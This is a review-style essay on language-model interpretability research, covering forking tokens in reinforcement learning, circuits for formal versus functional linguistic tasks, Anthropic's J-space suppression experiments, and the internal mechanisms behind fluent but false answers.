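Wang and colleagues called the top fifth "forking tokens" and tested whether they matter for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems and training favors the choices that led to correct answers. Updating a 32-billion-parameter model on only the forking tokens raised its score on the 2025 AIME by 11 points more than updating it on every token. An 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Training on only the other 80 percent of tokens worked much worse.

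These results concern a fifth of all tokens, so they do not show that connectives produced the gains. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also found words such as "since" and "thus" among high-entropy tokens, but other results are more mixed. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan the solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the top 1 percent of tokens by entropy were mostly line breaks and terms such as "sqrt". "But" and "Wait" appeared instead among the tokens that the model had written despite giving them a low probability.

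High entropy can also reflect a choice of wording that doesn't affect the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model whose probability is split between "company" and "company's". The paper instead tests a token by substituting others at the same point and having the model finish the solution several times. The token counts as a fork only if replacing it changes the outcome.

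Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these kinds of uncertainty mathematically. They divide the vocabulary into a scaffold, made up of connectives and formatting, and everything else, which they call content. If s is the total probability of the scaffold, the entropy splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(s) + s · H(scaffold) + (1 − s) · H(content)

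The first term is the uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next. The others are the uncertainty about which scaffold token and which content token it would be. Suppose a model gives "12" a probability of 50 percent and divides the rest equally between "so", "but", "wait" and "thus". Then

H = 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 1.39

At another point, the model is certain to write a number but undecided between "12" and "7". The entropy there is only 0.69, even though this second point is the only one where the content is undecided. Ranking the two points by total entropy would therefore put them in the wrong order for someone looking for uncertainty about content.

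Papamichalis and Ruane measured the split in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Connectives and formatting accounted for about 21 percent of the high-entropy positions in the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and 41 percent in a model of the same size trained to imitate a reasoning model.

In the second model, the connective also carried 0.81 nats, or about 1.2 bits, of information about the first content token after it. The program draws the connective at random from the model's probabilities, so when the preceding text is the same, this dependence means that the connective influences what follows. Some of the influence may be grammatical, since "because" and "thus" lead into different kinds of clause. The direction of influence is still the reverse of that in "an accountant", where the coming noun determines the article.

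Diffusion language models can fill in the words of a text in any order. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) found that connectives had lower entropy when such a model chose its own order than when it wrote from left to right. The paper attributes this to the model losing alternatives too early. Once the model has filled in the next step, it has little choice left between "therefore" and "however", which suggests that much of the uncertainty at a connective is about the content to come.

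### Counting layers and counting words

When a model predicts the "an" in "an accountant", the features for "accountant" activate first, and they activate the features that promote "an". The order across layers is therefore the reverse of the order in the text. Studies of connectives have mostly looked at order in the text. They show that the choice of "however" can affect the next step, but they don't show whether the model selects "however" in an early layer or a late one.

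The order also depends on what counts as form. In multiple-choice questions, the model identifies the set of permitted answers before it chooses between them. A request for English takes effect one layer before the content does, while requests for other languages seem to take effect later. The model chooses the article in "an accountant" based on a noun it has already represented. "Form before content" therefore fairly describes multiple-choice answers and many common function words, but it is not a general rule.

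## Whether fluency and reasoning use separate machinery

To show that a model has separate parts for grammar and reasoning, researchers have to isolate or disable part of it and see which abilities remain. Finding that different kinds of words emerge at different layers is not enough. If determiners rank highest in a readout at layer 5 and nouns at layer 20, the later layers may still do grammatical work, and the nouns may depend on everything the early layers did. The strongest evidence would show that a model can lose either ability and largely keep the other, as people can.

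### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five open models: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. All five were base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Five of the tasks test formal competence and five test functional competence:

| Task | Competence | Example, with the expected word in bold |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | Formal | The keys on the cabinet **are** |
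| Gendered pronouns | Formal | The heroine went home because **she** |
| "Never" or "ever" | Formal | The customer has **never** |
| Categories of things | Formal | Roses are a type of **flower** |
| Plurals of invented words | Formal | One trult, two **trults** |
| Who receives an object | Functional | Alice and Bob went out, and Alice gave a drink to **Bob** |
| What is in a box | Functional | The apple is in Box F. Box F contains the **apple** |
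| Colors of objects | Functional | There is an orange book and a red cup. The book is **orange** |
| Later years | Functional | The war lasted from 1842 to 18**43** (or any later year) |
| Capitals | Functional | France, whose capital, **Paris** |

A circuit here is a set of connections, or edges, between attention heads, feed-forward networks, the input and the output. To find the circuit for verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues ran each model on prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and on corrupted versions such as "The key on the cabinet". The score, m, was the probability of verbs that agree with the original subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. An edge matters if replacing its value with the one from the corrupted run changes m.

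Testing every edge separately would take one run per edge, so they estimated the effects instead:

effect of the edge from u to v ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ is the output of part u on the normal prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. The last term is how fast the score changes with the input to part v, which they computed at several points between the two prompts. They then built the smallest circuit they could from the edges with the largest estimated effects, requiring a faithfulness of at least 0.85:

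faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

The circuit's score comes from a run in which every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on the normal prompts and −0.6 on the corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 0.42. The circuit recovers 1.02 of the 1.2-point gap between the model's two scores, so its faithfulness is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. The circuits were small, averaging 0.71 percent of a model's edges for verb agreement and 3 percent for colors.

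If a model had one set of machinery for formal competence, the formal circuits should share many edges with each other and few with the functional ones. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. They also ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness there. These are the medians:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Faithfulness on the other task |
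|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlap between circuits gives little sign of a separate formal system. The formal circuits shared only slightly more edges with each other than with the functional ones. The clearest groups were narrower. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital overlapped at 0.43, and those for the three tasks about tracking a situation averaged 0.27. The circuits for verb agreement, invented plurals and "never" also formed a group, but the task about later years was the next to join it.

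Formal and functional circuits may overlap because the functional prompts are also written in English. Hanna and colleagues therefore added two tasks without sentences, one with sums such as "25 + 3 =" and one that asked for the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones at 0.09 on average. Much of what the circuits shared was the model's feed-forward networks, all of which appeared in every circuit. Leaving out the edges common to all circuits at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

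Running circuits on each other's tasks can give a different result from measuring their overlap, because overlap counts every edge equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each edge contributes. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, so their overlap is 20 / 180 = 0.11. The first circuit may perform the second task fairly well if those 20 edges contribute most to that task, but it will hardly perform it at all if they are among the least important. The formal circuits seem to share relatively few edges, but ones that are useful for each other's tasks.

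Hanna and colleagues consider both measures valid. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks formed one group. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges. But a typical formal circuit recovers at least 85 percent of a model's performance on its own task and only 11 percent on another formal task. The results are therefore good evidence that formal tasks resemble each other inside a model, though weak evidence that a single grammar module handles them all.

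The corrupted prompts also limit what a circuit can contain. "France, whose capital," and "Italy, whose capital," have the same grammar, so the parts of the model that process grammar behave much the same way in both runs, and the comparison leaves them out of the circuit. Low overlap between the circuits for capitals and for verb agreement therefore cannot show that the model recalls a capital without using its grammatical machinery.

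The result also depends on which tasks are labeled formal and which functional. Knowing that roses are flowers counts as formal because it concerns word meaning, but the circuit for this task was one of the largest and contained much of several functional circuits.

### The disputed language network

According to Hanna and colleagues, an earlier study by AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) borrowed the method that neuroscientists use to find the language network in the brain. They recorded the activity of a model's neurons on sentences and on lists of non-words, and selected the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. These neurons predicted brain data better than randomly chosen ones did, and setting their activity to zero harmed the model's performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that they had found a language network.

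Hanna and colleagues object that the method probably selects outliers. Some neurons have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, so they can show a large difference between almost any two kinds of input. Models also depend on these neurons so heavily that recording their values less precisely can ruin performance. Setting them to zero could do the same, even if they have nothing to do with language. These neurons are also rarely zero, so zeroing them gives later layers input unlike anything in training.

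They make a similar criticism of Zhang and colleagues (2024), who identified a "core linguistic region" of weights. Setting those weights to zero damaged a model's abilities in several languages, but Zhang and colleagues did not check whether it damaged language more than other abilities.

The outlier explanation is plausible, but Hanna and colleagues base it on earlier findings about such neurons and did not repeat the ablation. A more direct test would remove equally large neurons that do not distinguish sentences from non-words, and measure reasoning as well as language. The damage that AlKhamissi and colleagues report shows that the neurons matter to the model, but not that they matter to language in particular.

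### Suppressing the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for activity that is necessary for reasoning but not for fluent writing. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They approximated each vector as the sum of a few Jacobian lens directions, each of which stands for one token. This sum is the vector's J-space part.

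In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once. Together they explained at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activity beyond what random directions would explain. Variance measures how much the activity changes from one text to another, so directions that explain little of it can still have a large effect on the output.

To suppress the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vector's component along each of the ten strongest lens directions at every token position. They left out the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the word the model was about to write. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers, and a control removed random directions instead.

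The intact model was nearly always right on two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Heavy suppression reduced its accuracy on these questions to nearly zero, but most next-token predictions in ordinary text changed much less. Where they did change, the new continuations were still plausible but more generic. In one passage, the original prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, but the suppressed model's prediction did not.

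Gurnee and colleagues then ran a wider set of fourteen tests. Twelve of them divide as follows:

| Little or no loss, even under heavy suppression | Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Two-step questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Decoding a simple cipher |
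| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translation |
| | Summarizing |
| | Writing sonnets |

The other two tests used the same school mathematics problems. Suppression hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

A general loss of ability would not easily produce this pattern, because the suppressed model did worse than a smaller model on some tasks while staying close to its own normal score on others. But the table doesn't separate formal from functional competence. Multiple-choice and trivia questions both test knowledge, yet only the trivia scores collapsed. Scores also fell on translation and sonnets, which depend heavily on skill with language. The tasks in the left column mostly involve judging a text or picking something from it, while those in the right column require the model to produce an answer that is not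 in the prompt.

Suppression could also harm the right-hand tasks for a reason unrelated to reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues spared only candidates for the next token, so they may have removed words the model was preparing to write a little later, which could matter for a translation or a rhyme. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model also has to compose text when it writes out the steps of a mathematics problem.

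Suppressing the J-space can also damage fluency. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it in roughly the first third of the layers where it is active, Claude still wrote coherent short stories, and another model rated their quality only modestly lower. In related tests, removing more directions or working in later layers tended to make the text incoherent. These experiments disable reasoning and leave most fluent writing in place, but no matching experiment disables grammar and leaves reasoning intact, so multi-step reasoning might simply be easier to disrupt than fluent writing.

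### Using a fact without naming it

A more controlled comparison keeps the fact the same and changes what the model has to do with it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. Claude had to continue the passage, say whether it switched languages partway through, name the language, or answer a question that depended on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it. The researchers then swapped the lens directions for two languages, such as Spanish and French, at the question's tokens.

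After the exchange, Claude called a Spanish passage French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the word for "hello" as "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed a French sentence in the middle of it. The exchange changed how Claude named the language and answered questions about it in almost every trial, but largely did not affect the other two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks, so finding a word in the J-space does not show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

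The exchange did not change the passage's tokens, so the model could still infer the language from them. This may be why it kept writing in Spanish. It cannot fully explain the difference between the two tasks, because the same tokens were available when the model named the wrong language.

Line length gave a similar result. Claude can continue a text with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires some record of how many characters each line has. In eleven passages, almost no numbers appeared in the readouts while Claude did this, but they did appear when it was asked how long the lines were. In one case, replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties inside the model changed its answer from "46" to "65" but did not move its line breaks. Numbers appeared even more often when Claude had to give only the first letter of the count written as a word, and there the same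 replacement changed its answer from "F" to "S".

In the part-of-speech experiment, Claude read a passage that called for an adjective next. When asked to predict the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the top ten tokens of the readout at any point in the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. The results were similar for tense, British or American spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone. In each case the model used the property to choose a word, but the property's name appeared mainly when the model was asked about it.

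These readouts alone don't show that grammar lies outside the J-space, since a model can choose an adjective without needing the word "adjective". In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to detect tense, part of speech, capitalization and programming language directly, and removed each probe's J-space part. They then told Claude to imagine that a text had a different property, for example that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense.

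The instruction typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations but moved the probe by at most about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six. For example, a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, even though "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. The model therefore represents tense outside its J-space, and it can bring the word "past" into the J-space without changing that representation.

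### Separate directions, shared parts

A concept such as "soccer" is represented partly inside the J-space and partly outside it. To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before Claude answered, they swapped its choice for another item in the category, using only one part of each concept's vector.

The J-space part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in only 5 percent. Holding the relevant J-space activity at its original value reduced that 5 percent to zero. The rest of the vector therefore seems to have affected the answer only by changing the J-space in later layers.

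Two features of this test favor the J-space. The researchers found its directions by searching for activity that makes the model say particular words, so we would expect them to affect which word it says. The researchers also scaled both parts to the same size. The J-space part, with 6.5 percent of the variance, is normally about a quarter as long as the rest, so scaling made it roughly four times stronger relative to the rest than usual, and the test therefore measures which part has more influence for its size.

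Two-step reasoning questions are a better test, because the exchanged word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, exchanging the unspoken intermediate concept produced the corresponding new answer in 70 percent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for Haiku 4.5. This exchange took effect in earlier layers than a direct exchange of the two answers did, so it probably didn't work by inserting the new answer.

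Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 90 questions, using a representation of the intermediate concept obtained without the lens. The J-space part of the representation changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, and the rest of it changed the answer in 28 percent. With the concept's J-space activity held fixed, that 28 percent fell to 6 percent. So most of the effect again went through the J-space, but the gap between the two parts was smaller than when the model only had to name something.

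In a commentary invited by Anthropic, neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe the J-space as a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, rather than a separate group of neurons (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In another of the invited commentaries, Butlin and his co-authors, who research AI consciousness, add that the processing outside the J-space may not form self-contained modules either. They suggest that a model may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in how sophisticated and how connected they are.

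The closest thing to dedicated machinery is a small group of attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to find the 1 percent of heads in these layers that best copy J-space content between tokens. Switching those heads off removed a third of the leading words from the J-space at the worst-affected layers, compared with 14 percent for the same number of random heads. But it changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. These heads affect the J-space much more than they affect ordinary prediction, though they are not completely separate from prediction.

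### Replications and remaining doubts

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the Jacobian lens is useful for reading it, but is less sure of the finer claims about that memory's structure, some of which may not hold in other models.

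Nanda also considers another explanation for the two-step results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with the request for a capital, without using "France" as a separate step. Swapping "France" for another country would then work because "France" and "Paris" have something in common. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because swapping the country worked better in the middle layers than swapping the capital. On some Qwen prompts, though, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the evidence for a separate intermediate step is weaker there.

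*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, gives a smaller demonstration on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. It applied two lenses to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" became visible only after layer 26. This supports using the Jacobian lens on small open models, but it is one prompt with no intervention, so it provides little evidence about whether fluency and reasoning use separate machinery. The article also describes the selectivity Anthropic found as substantial but not absolute.

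The lens can distort these results in both directions. Because it covers only single tokens, it represents "photosynthesis" through fragments such as "phot". Nanda expects that removing a lens direction will usually remove only part of a concept and may disturb something else. The model might therefore still succeed at a task because part of the concept remained, or fail because of the side effects. The random-direction control checks for general damage, but not for damage to closely related concepts.

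The contrast between "automatic" and "flexible" tasks also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues propose that one could define an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space, but then automatic tasks survive its suppression by definition. The claim that they survive is informative only if someone can predict which tasks will do so, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet do this for an arbitrary task. Their division also differs from the one between formal and functional competence, since they count one-step factual recall as automatic, whereas Hanna and colleagues use the recall of capitals as a functional task.

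Some reasoning also seems to bypass the J-space. Replacing one country with another changed the model's answers about facts such as the capital, language or continent in 42 of 48 trials. The same procedure failed in all 48 trials on relations between small numbers. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 and then 42 on the way to 49. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But replacing the 4 or the 17 with another number had almost no effect. The model either did the first addition outside the J-space or represented those two numbers in a form the lens could not find.

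## How a fluent sentence comes to be wrong

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude kept writing fluent prose but failed two-step questions. An intact model that writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could be failing in a similar way, with the parts that build the sentence working normally while recall of the capital fails. Researchers call fluent false statements like this hallucinations.

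### Filling the slot

After a model writes "The capital of Australia is", the sentence has a slot for a city. Some token will always have the highest probability, whether or not the middle layers have retrieved the capital. According to the slot-filling explanation, if they haven't, the model fills the slot with a familiar city.

Researchers can test this explanation on cases where the model is wrong. The right answer should have a low probability and leave little trace in the layers. The wrong answer should be a default, so removing the layers that recall facts should barely change its probability.

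Both grammar and training lead a model to expect a name in the slot. Grammar alone does not require one, since, as Gupta and colleagues point out, a model can continue "The capital of USA is" with "the best city in the world", which names no capital. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave short questions to instruction-tuned and base models. The tuned models began the answer with their first token, while the base models wrote filler first.

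Slot-filling is easiest to see where there is no fact to recall. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-1.5B with 22 openings about invented people, places and theories, such as "The Treaty of Borgovia, signed in", and sampled 20 continuations of each. By Akarlar's counts, the model made up specific details in 393 of the 440 continuations, or 89 percent. The figure is rough, because a program sorted the continuations by matching key phrases, and it comes from one small model.

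Wrong answers to real questions are harder to interpret. If they were defaults, they might settle at earlier layers than right answers do. Gupta and colleagues repeated their fact-recall measurements on wrong answers, using Google's Gemini 2.5 to find continuations that named the wrong thing and to mark where the name ended. The first token of a multi-token name needed more layers than a one-token name when the answer was right, but not when it was wrong.

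Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong name takes less effort, which loosely fits slot-filling. But the right and wrong answers came from different questions, and the wrong names may have been more common.

### A stronger association

A model could also write "Sydney" because its training text links Sydney to Australia more strongly than it links Canberra. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, built a general account on this idea. They define a subsequence as any set of tokens from a text in their original order, whether or not they are next to each other. The association between a subsequence s of the prompt and a piece of output o is:

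Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o is in the output, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o is in the output)]

Suppose a model mentions Elton John in 1 percent of its outputs overall, but in 5 percent of those where the prompt contains "Lion King". Then Ψ = log 5 ≈ 1.6. If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s), over all subsequences s of the prompt

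When two answers are about equally common overall, the model picks the one with the larger sum of associations. In one example, OLMo-7B had to complete the name of a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model favored singers who were born elsewhere. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John more likely. Elton John wrote songs for that film, but not having watched it is little evidence of who the singer is.

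Sun and colleagues look for what triggers an error by putting parts of the original prompt into many random contexts and counting how often the same wrong answer returns. They report that this finds causes better than methods that score each token within a single prompt. The triggers they found also matched associations in OLMo's training text, which is public.

This is good evidence that particular words in a prompt can produce a wrong answer, which a generic default would not explain. Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly that hallucinations arise when more frequent but false associations outweigh true ones. But their framework can describe almost any error. When neither answer is strongly associated with the prompt, they attribute the error to chance, and this includes errors about facts the model never learned. The independence assumption is also unrealistic, since "not" can reverse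 the effect of the words around it.

A model can answer from an association it learned in training even when the prompt contains the answer. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied models that had to answer from tables and graphs written out as text. When the models made errors, their feed-forward layers had failed to represent the supplied facts, and the models relied on what they had learned in training instead. Their attention also tended to concentrate on structural shortcuts in the text, but this varied more between tasks.

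### The right answer in second place

If slot-filling explained most errors, the right answer should rarely be a strong candidate when a model gets a question wrong. Yeom and colleagues tested this on 3,000 trivia questions. A right answer can start in several ways, so they added up the probabilities of all its possible first tokens:

M = Σ P(v), over the first tokens v of every accepted form of the right answer

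The correct answer to one question was "Saint Basil's Cathedral". The model split about half of its probability among three ways to begin that answer: "Saint" (24 percent), "C" (13 percent) and "St" (12 percent). But it wrote "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which was the most likely single token at 31 percent.

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if M was at least 0.2. These are their results for six of the nine instruction-tuned models, with both percentages given as shares of all the model's wrong answers:

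| Model | Wrong answers out of 3,000 | M at least 0.2 | M at least 0.2 and a wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The figures in the last column are much stronger evidence than those in the middle one. In roughly four out of five commitment failures, the model's first token was acceptable but the continuation was wrong, as in "Adam Levine" where the answer was "Adam Smith", so a high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model had identified Adam Smith as the answer.

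Scoring may also have inflated the middle column. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained none of the accepted forms. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B answered 33 percent of the questions correctly. Yu and colleagues measured 37 and 67 percent for the same model on the two question sets that Yeom and colleagues drew from. The prompts differed, which may explain the gap. But if the scoring rejected some correct answers, those answers would appear in the table as errors with a high M.

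The remaining cases, where the first token was wrong, do conflict with simple slot-filling, because the right answer was a serious candidate. In small models, it sometimes lost because its probability was split between spellings, as with Saint Basil's. In the largest tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability was on one token, so splitting was not the reason. In Llama-3.1-70B, the wrong token had an average probability of 49 percent and was about one and a half times as likely as all forms of the right answer combined.

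Yeom and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which they argue makes a model more decisive whether it is right or wrong. In the tuned models, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size, from 31 to 57 percent in Qwen and from 33 to 49 percent in Llama. In the base models, it stayed near 30 percent at every size. The comparison covers only these two model families.

Ordinary uncertainty could still explain many of these errors. Yeom and colleagues found that M was a good guide to accuracy, so a model with an M of 0.3 was right about 30 percent of the time. Its wrong answers, about 70 percent of the total, all count as commitment failures. A model that has narrowed the answer down to a few plausible cities can give the right one a probability of 0.2 without having recalled it.

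### Traces of the answer in middle layers

A right answer with a low final probability may still have left a trace in earlier layers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such traces in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions about people, books and other subjects. They compared each right answer with up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind, and counted it as readable if its first token scored higher than every decoy in the middle layers. With eight decoys, chance alone would make about 11 percent of answers readable.

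The right answer was readable in 23 to 42 percent of failures with the logit lens and in 33 to 43 percent with a tuned lens. A trained probe found it in 27 to 31 percent, compared with 10 to 15 percent for a probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of failures.

Some trace of the right answer therefore appears in a minority of failures, and the size of that minority depends on the method. In the other failures, the model may never have recalled the fact, or the lenses may have missed it.

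To see what these failures lacked, Ruscio and Thompson edited the final vector h. They changed how far it points along u, the direction of the right answer's first token, to a value T that was typical of the model's successes:

h′ = h + (T − h · u) u

The edit put the right token first in 83 to 92 percent of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. But the edit uses the right answer, so this result is less impressive than it looks. Pushing the vector toward another city would presumably produce that city. The edit also worked less often on readable failures than on unreadable ones that started about equally far from success, so readable answers were not simply closer to being chosen.

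Comparing prompts gives better evidence about the cause. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that did not. They copied the vector entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failed one. The right token then ranked first in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the vector came from a different question. In these cases, the model had learned the fact but recalled it well enough for only one of the two prompts. The questions are not typical failures, because Ruscio and Thompson chose only those that the model answered correctly in one format.

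They also tested whether a general preference for common words causes the errors. The average final vector favored the wrong token over the right one in 67 to 82 percent of failures, and it tended to give common tokens higher scores. But removing the direction associated with frequency put the right token first in only 2 to 5 percent of failures. The preference may contribute to a wrong answer, but it is rarely the whole cause.

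This does not contradict Sun and colleagues, because a word can be strongly associated with a prompt without being common overall. For example, "Sydney" is much rarer than "the" but is strongly associated with "Australia".

### Whether the first word decides

A model that has named Sydney as Australia's capital will usually continue as if that were correct. Akarlar argues that a hallucination is an early commitment of this kind, which is easy to make and hard to reverse. Akarlar ran Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts, choosing tokens with some randomness. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two right and two wrong continuations. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", it wrote "Naypyidaw" in some runs and "Yangon" in others.

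The right and wrong runs had identical predictions until the first new token, and immediately after it their predictions differed sharply in 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed. This is almost true by definition for a prompt like the one about Myanmar, because the first new token begins the answer.

Akarlar's main result comes from patching. Copying a vector from a wrong run into a right one made the outcome wrong in up to 87.5 percent of trials, depending on the layer. Copying in the other direction made the outcome right in at most 33.3 percent. Averaged over all 28 layers, the figures were 68.5 and 16 percent. Akarlar concludes that wrong paths are more stable than right ones.

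The data do not establish this. Each layer's figure comes from only 24 trials on eight prompts. More importantly, the model was right on these prompts only 10.4 percent of the time without a patch. To measure how much the patch harmed correct runs, Akarlar would need to restart them at the same point without a patch and count how many went wrong. Without this control, the high rate may partly reflect how hard the prompts were.

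An early wrong word can lock in an error, but larger studies suggest that the first token often does not decide the answer. Most of the commitment failures that Yeom and colleagues found began with an acceptable token and went wrong later. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit while the model was writing, the first token was right in 83 to 93 percent of failures, but the whole answer was right in only 31 to 38 percent.

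### Late correction

Akarlar studied commitment from word to word, but a prediction can also change direction between layers. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, looked for this in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 278 pairs of prompts that differed in one feature, such as whether a statement contained "not". Each pair had two candidate answers, and the change reversed which one was right. For each prompt, Deng took the difference between the candidates' scores at every layer and then compared the two prompts:

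margin at layer k = score of candidate 1 − score of candidate 2

D at layer k = margin for prompt A − margin for prompt B

The subtraction cancels any general preference for one candidate, such as a preference for the more common word. If the "not" had no effect, both prompts would have the same margin and D would be zero. Deng found that D often had the wrong sign in the middle layers, so the "not" was shifting the prediction in the wrong direction. The sign usually became correct only near the last layer.

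Deng copied vectors from the middle layers into a neutral prompt, and they pushed the model toward the wrong word, so the effect was not just an artifact of the logit lens. But the lens exaggerated it in Llama-3-8B, giving 0.72 where the copied vectors gave 0.023.

To test whether late layers were correcting the errors, Deng then removed what the last 15 percent of layers add to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the original pairs fell only from 98 to 95 percent, but the failures were concentrated where the middle layers had most strongly favored the wrong answer. In that third of the pairs, 11 percent of answers changed, compared with none in the third where the middle layers had favored the wrong answer least. On another set of prompts, testing who did what to whom, the figures were 29 and 3 percent.

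This is fairly good evidence that late layers can rescue an answer. It is weaker evidence about how hallucinations arise, because the models answered at least 97 percent of the original pairs correctly and the prompts did not test factual recall. Instruction tuning strengthened the late-layer effect in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters but slightly weakened it in Llama-3-8B. One independent researcher conducted the whole study.

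Later layers probably correct some predictions and spoil others. Ruscio and Thompson found right answers in middle layers that the final layer did not choose, which seems to conflict with Deng's findings. But they studied only cases where the model's final answer was wrong, and Deng studied mostly cases where it was right, so neither sample could show both directions of change.

### Contrasting two versions of a model

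If facts enter a prediction late, comparing the final prediction with an earlier one might reveal them. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this idea. At each token, it picks the early layer whose readout differs most from the final one, then favors words whose probability has risen between the two. Yu and colleagues describe the general method with this formula:

score of token v = log P_full(v) − λ log P_weak(v)

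P_full is the complete model's prediction, P_weak is a less capable version of it, and λ sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose the complete model gives "Sydney" 45 percent and "Canberra" 40 percent, while the weak version gives them 50 and 10 percent. With λ = 0.2, the scores are:

Sydney: log 0.45 − 0.2 × log 0.50 ≈ −0.66

Canberra: log 0.40 − 0.2 × log 0.10 ≈ −0.46

"Canberra" now ranks first, because the layers missing from the weak version had raised its probability most. But if the weak version gives both cities 0.001 percent, the formula adds the same amount to each and "Sydney" still ranks first.

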